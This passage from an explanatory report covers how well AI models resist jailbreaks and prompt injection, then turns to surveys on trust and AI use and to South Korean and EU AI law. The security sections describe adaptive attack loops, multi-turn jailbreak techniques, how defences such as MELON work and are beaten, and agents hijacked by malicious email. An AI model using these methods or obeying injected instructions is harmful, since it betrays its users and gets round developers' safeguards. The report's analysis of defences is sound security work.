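Rehberger's attack was adaptive, meaning he designed it for the specific system he was targeting. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Most of the defences had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero.

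Their automated attacks ran in a loop. Software proposed a set of attacks, scored how close each came to working, and used the best to produce the next set. For each defence, the researchers chose the version of the loop they thought most likely to beat it.

| Type of defence | How it works | How often adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Marks trusted text, repeats the user's request or adds a carefully tuned warning | Above 95% for all three |
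| Training on known attacks | Teaches the model to ignore or refuse them | 96% and 100% for two; every case tested for the third |
| Separate detectors | Flag suspicious text before or after the model handles it | Above 90% for three; 71% for the fourth |
| Secret checks | Look for signs that outside text has changed the model's task | 76% to 95% for one; every case tested for the other |

MetaSecAlign, one of the trained models, let through only 2 per cent of attacks on a standard test, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time in the same setting. The standard test used a fixed list of attacks, so a defence can learn the features of those attacks without learning to resist attacks in general, much as the TrojAI detectors fitted the details of a particular competition round. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are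 often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

People did even better than the software. More than 500 took part in an online competition to beat some of these defences, and collectively they succeeded in every scenario. On the subset where the researchers compared the two, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases. A low score against automated attacks in a system card therefore does not show that the system would withstand a few hundred determined people.

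The study does not show that nine in ten attacks on real products succeed, because the researchers gave themselves generous computing power and some attacks used feedback that a company could withhold, such as a detector's confidence score. They tested each defence largely by itself, whereas a company can also watch for suspicious patterns and close an attacker's account. An attacker who can download the model faces none of these obstacles and can practise in private.

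Tests that send only one message also miss attacks spread over several messages. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes how the technology company Cisco tested 15 models without added safeguards. Cisco calls its attacks prompt injections, but they include techniques such as role play and rephrasing a refused request, which are usually called jailbreaks.

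| Model | Success with one message | Success over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 resisted single-message attacks better than Claude Opus 4.6, and Nova Micro resisted them least. When attacks continued over a conversation, Claude did better than GPT, and Nova Micro did far better than Gemini or Grok. Switching on Grok's reasoning cut the success rate of attacks over a conversation from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent.

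### A small chance, many times over

If each attempt at an attack has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the developer would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about 0.01 per cent.

Repeated attacks are seldom independent, since a model that resists one version of an attack will probably resist a similar one. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested while operating a computer through its ordinary screen interface. The first prompt injection succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78 per cent by the eighth, but it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6 per cent, probably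 because some targets resisted almost every attack.

Anthropic's added safeguards reduced the figure after 200 attempts to 57.1 per cent. In a restricted programming environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without them. How well an agent resists manipulation may depend as much on what it can see and do as on which model runs it.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, did much better. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0 per cent with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic itself published the comparison, and attackers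 who adapt their methods could succeed more often than this fixed set of attacks did.

An attacker can also target many people once each. If a malicious email had a 0.2 per cent chance of hijacking each agent that read it, sending it to 10,000 agents would hijack 20 of them on average. That may be enough for a criminal looking for any victim, but a 0.2 per cent chance of success would be much more discouraging to a saboteur targeting one particular control room.

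### How much work a jailbreak takes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that this took 40 times as long for the newer of two models released six months apart. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

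Models do not automatically become harder to jailbreak as they become more capable. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports needing about five hours to jailbreak one model for help with biological weapons or similar misuse, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The developer had focused on preventing misuse of the first kind. A utility should not assume that a model well protected against biological misuse is equally well protected against misuse in the utility's own industry.

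In July 2026, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared how well four leading models resisted jailbreaks. The researchers built the jailbreaks from 67 publicly known or adapted techniques, such as role play, false claims of authority and coded text. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-chosen ones on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of five areas.

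| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

More than three-quarters of the experts' combinations worked on Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues attribute such failures to missing safeguards that other companies already use, so xAI and Google could presumably fix many of them without new research. A terrorist turned away by one company can go to another, so even the best-defended model does little to reduce the overall danger while a poorly defended one of similar ability remains available.

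The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not prove that the models were secure, because FAR.AI did not test attacks that learn from a model's responses. In February 2026, AISI had published one such attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. AISI's experts also found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. FAR.AI's random and expert searches found none in GPT-5.5.

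Developers' more recent figures mostly show further progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not count any additional requests that the separate classifiers would stop. OpenAI adds that Astra holds up better over long sequences of actions, an improvement that single-message tests would miss.

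A customer who trusts one version of an AI model cannot assume that the next will be at least as secure. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol disclosed "regressions in jailbreak resistance", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI responded by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests.

Prompt injection remains harder to stop when the instructions arrive through outside material. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 per cent in October 2026 against injections placed directly in the prompt, but 97.13 per cent against indirect ones. The failure rate was almost 300 times as high for indirect injections, which matter most to an agent reading web pages and email. Attacks are still becoming less successful in general, and an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had already noted this trend for prompt injection.

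Companies and their critics sometimes disagree about what counts as a successful attack. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. A common scale would make such disputes easier to settle if outsiders could check how companies apply it.

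Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes developers adopting this approach. If two filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of attacks get past both. Nasr and colleagues are less optimistic because their attacks could beat several filters at once. An attacker who can see the filters' combined result can search for text that gets past all of them.

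The disagreement is partly about which layers of defense to combine. Two text classifiers trained on similar examples probably miss many of the same attacks, so the second adds little. A limit on an agent's permissions fails for different reasons than a classifier does, because clever wording cannot make an agent use a password it does not have.

### Does disclosure help attackers or defenders?

Nasr and colleagues' results give a rare measure of how much secrecy helps a defence. MELON, one of the defences they attacked, runs an agent a second time with a different, hidden request and checks whether it takes the same actions. If it does, the instructions probably came from the document and not from the user. The attack software succeeded 76 per cent of the time without any information about MELON, and 95 per cent of the time when the researchers gave it full details of the published method.

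Secrecy would therefore have stopped some attacks, but it would have left MELON's users badly exposed, perhaps without knowing it. Nasr and colleagues argue that concealing such weaknesses is more dangerous than publishing them, because companies would keep installing defences that only appear to work. Computer security has long followed a similar rule that a defence should work even if the attacker knows its design.

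The argument is weaker for a working attack that nobody has fixed yet. FAR.AI published its methods and results but sent the full transcripts privately to the companies concerned. Companies tend to block an attack once its exact wording is widely known, so publishing a prompt may help attackers only briefly against a model that runs on the company's own computers. But a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and the safeguards built into it may not last. In October 2026 AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of openly available protein models was effective, but that further training might undo it.

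Defenders can gain a lot from private disclosure. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI's testers design details for its safeguards against biological misuse, and the testers used this information to create attacks. OpenAI says its engineers strengthened the safeguards after each round and AISI tried again, from May until the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Outsiders without those details might have missed these weaknesses or found them only after the release.

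Some disclosures help both defenders and attackers. Anthropic published a detailed list of the harms that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. A hospital can use the list to decide what other protection it needs, but an attacker can also use it to choose where to begin. On balance, the evidence favours publishing test results and the general design of a defence, and withholding working attacks until the developer has had time to respond. These studies don't directly measure whether disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, and it could help attackers more where repairs are slow or impossible.

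### Do users trust resistant systems more?

FAR.AI, AISI, and Nasr and colleagues measured how often attacks succeed or how much work they take. Their results are good evidence about trustworthiness, but none of them tested whether people trust more resilient systems more, and neither did GARD or TrojAI.

The direct effect is probably small, because users often can't tell whether a defence has worked. When an agent ignores a malicious instruction in an email, its user usually sees nothing unusual, and the user may not notice a successful theft of data either. Users do notice when a filter blocks a legitimate request, so a stronger defence could make a system seem less competent to the people it protects.

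Specialists can judge a system's resistance to attack better than its operators can. A utility's security team could read FAR.AI's leaderboard, hire its own testers and refuse to buy a system that fails. The operators might then depend on the system because they trust the security team, without knowing anything about prompt injection. This works only if the team looks at adaptive tests. A vendor could also win approval by showing that none of last year's attacks succeeded, which is much weaker evidence of security.

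Resistance to attack can also affect how widely an AI system is used without changing anyone's trust in it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for access. If Anthropic thought Fable's safeguards were easy to bypass, far fewer people could use the model, however much they trusted it.

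## Do people and organisations need to trust AI before they use it?

Many people regularly use AI that they do not trust, so trust cannot be a precondition for using AI in general. Trust may still lead people to use AI more, or to let it make more important decisions. Organisations differ because a hospital or a bank may have to justify a system to a regulator before its staff can use it.

### Use without trust

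Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Sixty-six per cent said they intentionally used AI tools regularly, meaning at least every few months, in their personal lives, work or studies. Only 46 per cent said they were willing to trust AI. Even if everyone who was willing to trust AI also used it regularly, at least 20 per cent of respondents used it regularly without being willing to trust it (66 − 46).

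Those 20 were not necessarily hostile to AI, because 19 per cent of respondents were neither willing nor unwilling to trust it. Only 35 per cent were unwilling, so we can be sure only that at least 1 person in 100 was both unwilling and a regular user (66 + 35 − 100). Respondents also answered the trust question about just one of four subjects, chosen at random: AI in general, generative AI, AI in health care or AI in hiring and promotion. Someone could distrust software that ranks job applicants and still use a chatbot every day.

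Daily users provide clearer evidence that people can use AI without trusting its accuracy. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports a survey in which the polling company Gallup, working with Microsoft, interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries. Gallup asked whether they trusted AI to provide accurate information. In Ireland, the Netherlands, Canada, Britain and the United States, half or fewer of daily users said they did, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). If frequent use required trust in AI's accuracy, nearly all of them should have said yes.

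In *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026), the accounting firm EY reports a similar gap between use and confidence among 18,152 people in 23 markets. It found that 84 per cent had used AI in the previous six months and 66 per cent worried about AI systems being hacked, so at least half were in both groups. People who worry about hacking do not necessarily distrust the tools they use, but EY concludes that adoption is outpacing confidence. It attributes the rapid spread of AI less to growing trust than to familiarity with low-stakes everyday tasks, such as planning a route.

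### Countries that trust AI more usually use it more

Trust and use do tend to go together across countries, as these results from Gillespie and colleagues show.

| Country | Willing to trust AI | Use AI at least every few months |
|---|---|---|
| India | 76% | 92% |
| China | 68% | 89% |
| Norway | 54% | 71% |
| Hungary | 54% | 50% |
| United States | 41% | 53% |
| Lithuania | 34% | 69% |
| Netherlands | 33% | 43% |
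| Finland | 25% | 55% |

Across all 47 countries, the correlation between the two percentages is about 0.86. Part of this comes from the difference between emerging economies, where people report more trust and more use, and advanced ones, but the correlation is still about 0.7 within each group. There are also large exceptions. For example, Lithuanians are much less willing than Hungarians to trust AI, but much more likely to use it.

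Among individuals the link is weaker. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use, so trust is associated with about 23 per cent of the variation in use. Atf and Lewis analysed 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. If both correlations were causal, and explainability affected use only through trust, the correlation between explainability and use would be about 0.10 (0.20 × 0.48), and explainability would account for only about 1 per cent of the variation in use. This is a rough guide because the two studies measured different people and systems, but it suggests that an effect can weaken considerably from one step of the argument to the next.

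In Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), weekly use of AI at work was higher in the two countries where most people trusted AI. But it was no higher in China than in Brazil, even though more people in China trusted AI. The public relations firm asked about 1,000 people in each of five countries "How much do you trust the below technology?", with answers on a nine-point scale. In China, 87 per cent of people trusted AI and 60 per cent of employees used it at work every week. In Brazil, the figures were 67 and 61 per cent. In Germany, Britain and the United States, trust ranged from 32 to 39 per cent, and weekly use at work was 37 or 38 per cent.

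Some of the apparent enthusiasm for AI in poorer countries comes from who answers online surveys. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out that the Nigerians in Gillespie and colleagues' survey were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. It also cites data on whole populations in which AI use rises with a country's income per person, whereas Gillespie and colleagues found more use in emerging economies. Gallup found that 79 per cent of people in Singapore had used AI, compared with 3 per cent in Malawi, where only 12 per cent had heard of it. Distrust can hardly explain why the 88 per cent of Malawians who had not heard of AI do not use it.

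### Why the pattern does not settle the cause

People may use AI because they trust it, or come to trust it because they use it. Gallup's data cannot distinguish between the two, and Diego-Rosell told Gault that causality is "the biggest unanswered question" (*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 2026).

Edelman's results fit the idea that good experiences build trust. In Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States, trust in AI was 36 to 45 percentage points higher among people who said generative AI had significantly improved their understanding of complex ideas than among those who said it had made no real difference. But people who already trust AI may also be more likely to say it has helped them.

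Worry about AI does not fall steadily with use either. Cave, in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*, reports Gallup's finding that 68 per cent of daily users in the United States were worried about AI, compared with 80 per cent of less frequent users and 74 per cent of people who had never used it. Trying AI may make some people more worried, and they may then use it less.

Trust and use may also rise together because of a third factor, such as age. In Edelman's five countries, an average of 62 per cent of adults under 35 trusted AI, compared with 40 per cent of those aged 55 and over. Gillespie and colleagues found that younger people both trusted and used AI more. Age and education do not explain the differences between emerging and advanced economies, which remained when they controlled for both.

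Usefulness might explain why some people both use AI more and trust it more. In the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, Gillespie suggests that AI offers people in emerging economies greater relative benefits. For example, a farmer with no agronomist nearby may gain more from a chatbot than one who can telephone an expert, and so may use it more and think better of it. The Economics Observatory adds that workers in richer countries may see AI more as a threat to their jobs and know more about its risks.

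Politics can also affect the answers. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, reports that China was one of the few countries where trust in technology companies rose year over year, and attributes the rise to tight control of information and limits on the free press. If that is right, Chinese trust in AI may partly reflect how little people hear about its failures. A researcher told Cave that many Asian governments promote AI as a tool for economic development, which could increase use even if it didn't increase trust.

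Surveys of "trust in AI" also measure different things. A person may believe what a chatbot says about tax law and still not trust the company behind it with a tax return. Gallup asks about accuracy. Gillespie and colleagues found that 65 per cent of people had faith in AI's technical ability, but only 52 per cent considered it safe, secure and ethically sound. Edelman's annual survey, *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026), covers 33,938 people in 28 countries, and Jones reports that it found a 3-point fall in trust in technology companies.

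Trust in AI can differ from trust in the government to regulate it. In a 2025 Ipsos poll reproduced by Stanford HAI, 54 per cent of people across 30 countries trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31 per cent in the United States and 33 per cent in Hungary. Yet in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 54 per cent of Hungarians were willing to trust AI itself.

These surveys are also weak evidence about trust in systems that run in the background. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that when Gallup tested its questions on 48 people in four countries, most took "AI" to mean chatbots and often left out search tools and predictive business systems. People who say in such a survey that they distrust AI are probably not thinking of the software that balances their electricity grid.

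### When use rises and trust falls

In 17 countries, AI use at work rose while trust in AI fell, which suggests that distrust does not strongly hold back adoption. Gillespie and colleagues compared these countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and two years later. The share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 per cent, and the share who said their organisation used AI rose from 34 to 71 per cent. Over the same period, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 per cent, and the share worried about it rose from 49 to 62 per cent.

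Whether trust has kept falling is less certain. Between November 2023 and October 2025, Edelman recorded increases in trust in all five countries it surveyed, ranging from 2 points in the United States to 14 in Brazil. In Brazil, Gillespie and colleagues had found a 14-point fall in willingness to rely on AI. The two periods only partly overlap and the questions were different, so both results could be correct.

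Software developers are a better test than the general public because they do similar work and know the tools well. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) presents a survey of more than 49,000 developers. The share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76 per cent in 2024 to 84 per cent in 2025, while the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43 to 33 per cent (The Decoder, *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*). The share who actively distrusted it rose from 31 to 46 per cent (The Letter Two, *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises*, 2025). If the same developers answered both questions, at least 30 per cent used or planned to use tools whose accuracy they distrusted (84 + 46 − 100).

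Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, notes that the company recruited respondents mainly through its own channels, so they may not be typical of all developers. The results also don't rule out that trust affects use. Use might have risen faster if trust had held steady, and better tools or pressure from employers could have outweighed the growing distrust.

Waters thinks developers now treat AI as a fast but fallible collaborator and check what it produces. Working this way can save time even when the tool is usually wrong. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to write a piece of code by hand, or 15 minutes to get it from an AI tool and test it. If the code fails the test, the developer writes it by hand. The tool saves time on average if it is right more than a quarter of the time (15 ÷ 60) and the test catches every error. A developer who tests everything risks little if the tool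 fails, and so hardly needs to trust it.

In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, however, 66 per cent of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent had made mistakes at work because of AI. Half were afraid of being left behind if they did not use it. Use without trust is therefore sometimes sensible and sometimes careless, and a country that counted only how many people used AI could not tell which.

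None of these surveys changed people's trust and then recorded whether they used AI more. The experiments on explanations come closer, but they mostly measured whether people accepted advice they had already been shown, not whether they would have chosen to consult the AI. A utility could run a more direct test by giving randomly chosen operators accurate evidence of how reliable an optional forecasting tool is. It could then measure operators' trust and count how often they opened the tool over the next few months. This test would still be imperfect, because the evidence might also teach operators what the tool was useful for.

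### Why some people rarely use AI

Edelman also asked people who used AI less than once a month why they didn't use it more, and let them choose one or more reasons from a list.

| Reason for rarely using AI | Brazil | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any concern about trust or data** | 53% | 43% | 57% | 55% | 70% |
| "I do not trust AI technology" | 16% | 5% | 37% | 34% | 43% |
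| **Any lack of interest, need or opportunity** | 33% | 40% | 56% | 60% | 55% |
| No need to use AI | 14% | 17% | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| **Discomfort with new technology, or not knowing where to start** | 13% | 15% | 20% | 19% | 12% |

Edelman concludes that trust is a bigger obstacle than motivation, access or intimidation, but in its own figures this is not true of Britain, and in Germany the difference is one percentage point. The trust category also includes worries about privacy. The narrower reason, "I do not trust AI technology", was more common than having no need for AI in the United States and, by 2 points, in Brazil, but less common in the other three countries. Distrust seems to keep some people away from AI, especially Americans, but a lack of need matters about as much.

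Edelman's other main evidence is a statistical analysis in which people who trusted AI were about 16 per cent more likely to be what it calls enthusiastic adopters, after allowing for their other answers. This result is based on how people said they felt about the growing use of AI, from "resistant" to "passionate", not on whether they used it. Richard Edelman (2025), who runs the firm, describes public unease about jobs and a poor understanding of what AI offers the average consumer. Better explanations of how a model works would do little about either problem.

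### Organisations decide differently

In an organisation, a few people decide what many others may use. They can keep AI out of a whole hospital if they distrust it, or introduce it against the staff's wishes if they trust it. In Britain and the United States, more than two-thirds of people who distrusted AI told Edelman they felt generative AI was being forced on them.

The White House's AI Action Plan names distrust among the causes of slow adoption in large organisations, but in official business surveys firms reported other obstacles more often. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked firms in 2023 what made AI hard to adopt, 39 per cent had difficulty identifying a use for it, 21 per cent mentioned cost and 16 per cent mentioned skills. Distrust was not among the three most common answers. Researchers at the US Census Bureau likewise found that firms without AI mostly thought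 it did not apply to their business. Both surveys predate today's much more capable systems, and a manager who distrusts AI may simply report having no use for it. Still, the surveys suggest that many firms had not reached the point where trust would decide whether they adopted AI.

Trust may matter more when a company wants to expand its use of AI beyond a few tools for individual employees. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, argues this in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*. He believes that AI is widely used in software development but not yet widely trusted, and that this gap affects how quickly companies can expand their use of it. He has a commercial interest in the claim, because his company sells services to businesses that want reliable information for their AI tools.

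Employees may use AI even when their organisation is cautious about it. Almost half of the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive company information into public chatbots, and 57 per cent had hidden their use of AI. Only 40 per cent said their workplace had a policy on generative AI. An organisation that approves no AI systems because it trusts none of them may therefore still have a lot of AI use that it cannot supervise.

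Regulated organisations may need more than their own trust in an AI system before they can use it. Doctors may have complete confidence in a diagnostic system that they cannot lawfully use until a regulator has approved it. The regulator may accept good trial results and require no explanation of how the system works. But US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, so a bank that cannot extract those reasons from its model cannot lawfully use it to reject people, however accurate it is.

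Regulation does not necessarily make employees reluctant about AI, though. In Edelman's survey, 43 per cent of employees in financial services embraced the growing use of AI at work and 25 per cent rejected it, compared with 20 per cent and 35 per cent in transport. Some of the groups were small, but the results suggest that the kind of work people do affects their attitude at least as much as how heavily governments regulate that work.

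### What defence and intelligence officials want

At a cybersecurity conference in September 2025, senior US officials and technology executives said that advanced AI must be explainable and transparent from the outset to gain the government's trust, according to DefenseScoop's *Transparency is key as AI gets smarter, experts say* (2025). Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, also called for human supervision, describing AI as an "intelligence amplifier" for people who keep watch over everything it does.

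Joseph Larson of OpenAI, a former Pentagon AI official, observed that individuals had already adopted ChatGPT in huge numbers, while government agencies also had to consider infrastructure, data and above all security. He said the security questions become harder when AI acts inside an agency's systems with its own authority, rather than only informing people's work. Jason Payne of Microsoft named security, governance and explainability as ways to build trust, but he also expected people to understand AI better as they used it more, so in his account some of the trust comes after adoption.

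The Pentagon has not waited for full explainability before adopting AI. In July 2025 it announced agreements with xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to speed up its use of their most advanced models. That same month, the White House described the inner workings of such models as poorly understood. The agreements show that a defence ministry can adopt AI widely before anyone can explain it, and keep stricter conditions for particular uses. They do not mean that commanders will rely on the models in combat, and the Pentagon may limit them to tasks where people can check the results.

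### Where trust acts as a gate

Trust matters more when nobody checks the AI's work before it takes effect. Suppose a correct action brings a gain G and a wrong one causes a loss L. Letting the AI act is worthwhile on average only if its probability of being right is greater than:

L / (G + L)

If a chatbot's route saves a driver 10 minutes when it is right and adds 10 minutes when it is wrong, the chatbot is worth using if it is right more than half the time. If automatic switching on a power grid saves $1,000 each time it works but causes a $10 million blackout when it fails, it has to be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. People who disagree about whether the chatbot is right 70 or 90 per cent of the time can therefore all sensibly use it to plan a journey, while even a small doubt about the switching system is enough to rule it out.

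People who trust AI are much more willing to delegate tasks to it. Edelman asked people whether they could see themselves fully handing over important financial tasks to an AI in the near future, and 67 per cent of those who trusted AI said yes, compared with 11 per cent of those who distrusted it. The results for health care and major purchases were almost the same. These answers are predictions, and people are often wrong about what they will do, but the gaps between the two groups are much larger than those in ordinary use.

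Delegating tasks to AI is still uncommon. In EY's survey, 16 per cent of people had used AI that acts without human intervention in the previous six months, compared with 84 per cent who had used AI of any kind. Only 11 per cent let AI refill their shopping carts or manage banking tasks. Distrust may be one reason, but such systems are also newer and harder to get than chatbots, so the gap does not measure the effect of distrust.

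It also matters who makes the final decision. A YouGov poll cited by the Economics Observatory found that only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI in financial services. More Americans distrusted than trusted it in every sector except leisure and entertainment, where opinion was evenly balanced. That seems to conflict with Gillespie and colleagues' finding that health care was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of 47 countries. But they had told respondents that doctors would use the system to inform their decisions, so people may have been expressing trust in the doctors.

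A grid operator could therefore use a chatbot to summarise maintenance reports without trusting it, by checking anything important against the originals. The operator would need much better evidence before letting an AI system switch lines unattended, and a regulator might have to accept that evidence too. Public opinion could influence the decision through politicians, but the operator could install the system without its customers trusting it or even knowing about it.

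## Does more trustworthy AI make a country more competitive?

No study has shown that a country gains on its rivals by making its AI easier to explain, more open or harder to attack. South Korea and the European Union have passed laws based partly on this idea, but their strictest rules have hardly begun to apply. More evidence comes from the world market for AI models, where many companies have chosen cheap models even when others resisted attack much better. Governments have sometimes cut off technology they considered insecure, which can reduce the supplying country's exports even if its customers are satisfied.

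### South Korea's law

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, links trust and competitiveness in its first article. The act's aims include "strengthening national competitiveness by establishing essential regulations" for the sound development of AI and for trust, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The News International's *South Korea passes world's first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation* reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called the law a foundation for Korea's ambition to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

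Eichen (2026) divides the duties it places on companies into three tracks:

- **Transparency:** Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and must label what generative AI produces.
- **Safety:** Developers must take safety measures for models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that Cooley (2026) reports.
- **High-impact AI:** Companies must give a meaningful explanation of the system's results, the main criteria behind them and a summary of the training data. They must also protect users, let people supervise the system and keep records of what they did to make it safe.

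The act lists energy supply as a high-impact area, so it could cover a system that runs a power grid. It might not cover one that only advises human operators, because the government describes high-impact AI as fully automated, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a lawyer who wrote a guide to the act for companies, is more cautious and recommends a closer review of any AI that strongly influences decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money.

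When the act took effect, the government believed that no service in Korea counted as high-impact AI and that no model anywhere met the criteria for the safety rules. It also promised a grace period of at least a year without investigations or penalties. After that, a company that ignores an order to comply can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,300), which is a negligible amount for a large developer.

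Companies have complained mainly about unclear rules and having to go first. Lim Jung-wook, co-head of South Korea's Startup Alliance, described "a bit of resentment" among them. Policymakers argue that moving early will help Korea shape international rules, but an unnamed law professor quoted in The Korea Herald's *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI* called it a race for headlines. In August 2026, Lee was still advising companies to start by listing the AI systems they use, which suggests many had not yet done so.

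These are hopes and complaints rather than results, and a year without investigations will produce little evidence about compliance. Even if Korea's AI industry grows quickly, it will be hard to attribute the growth to the rules on trust, because a Korean company that wins an order abroad may have won it thanks to a subsidy. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists 17 articles in the chapter on developing AI technology and industry, including support for start-ups, overseas expansion and the cost of using AI. The chapter on ethics and trustworthiness has ten. Amendments that took effect in July added more help for public bodies adopting AI.

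### Is trust Europe's selling point?

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure or assess applicants for credit. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that describe its accuracy, its limits and any known circumstances in which it could cause harm. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Under it, developers must guard against attacks including, where relevant, data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

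None of this applies yet. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery will now take effect on 2 August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models and most of the disclosure rules kept their original dates, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

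The case for Europe's approach is that buyers often cannot judge an AI system for themselves. A hospital in Brazil choosing between two diagnostic systems may have no way to test their security, and could reasonably prefer one that meets strict European rules. The EU has some reputation to build on. In a spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, people tended to trust the EU more than the United States or China to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center, 2026).

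However, people can trust a regulator without buying the products it regulates, and Pew did not ask about purchases. The EU's rules also apply to foreign companies that sell there. An American company can advertise its compliance just as a French one can, so the rules could make European hospitals more willing to use AI without giving European developers any advantage. The same is true in Korea, and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* (2026) advises American companies to assess compliance before they launch a product.

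Strict rules at home might still prepare a country's companies for strict rules abroad. Lee and Nam (2026) report in ZDNet Korea that some in Korean industry expect the EU's new enforcement powers to have little extra effect within Korea, which already has its own AI law, but think companies expanding abroad need to respond.

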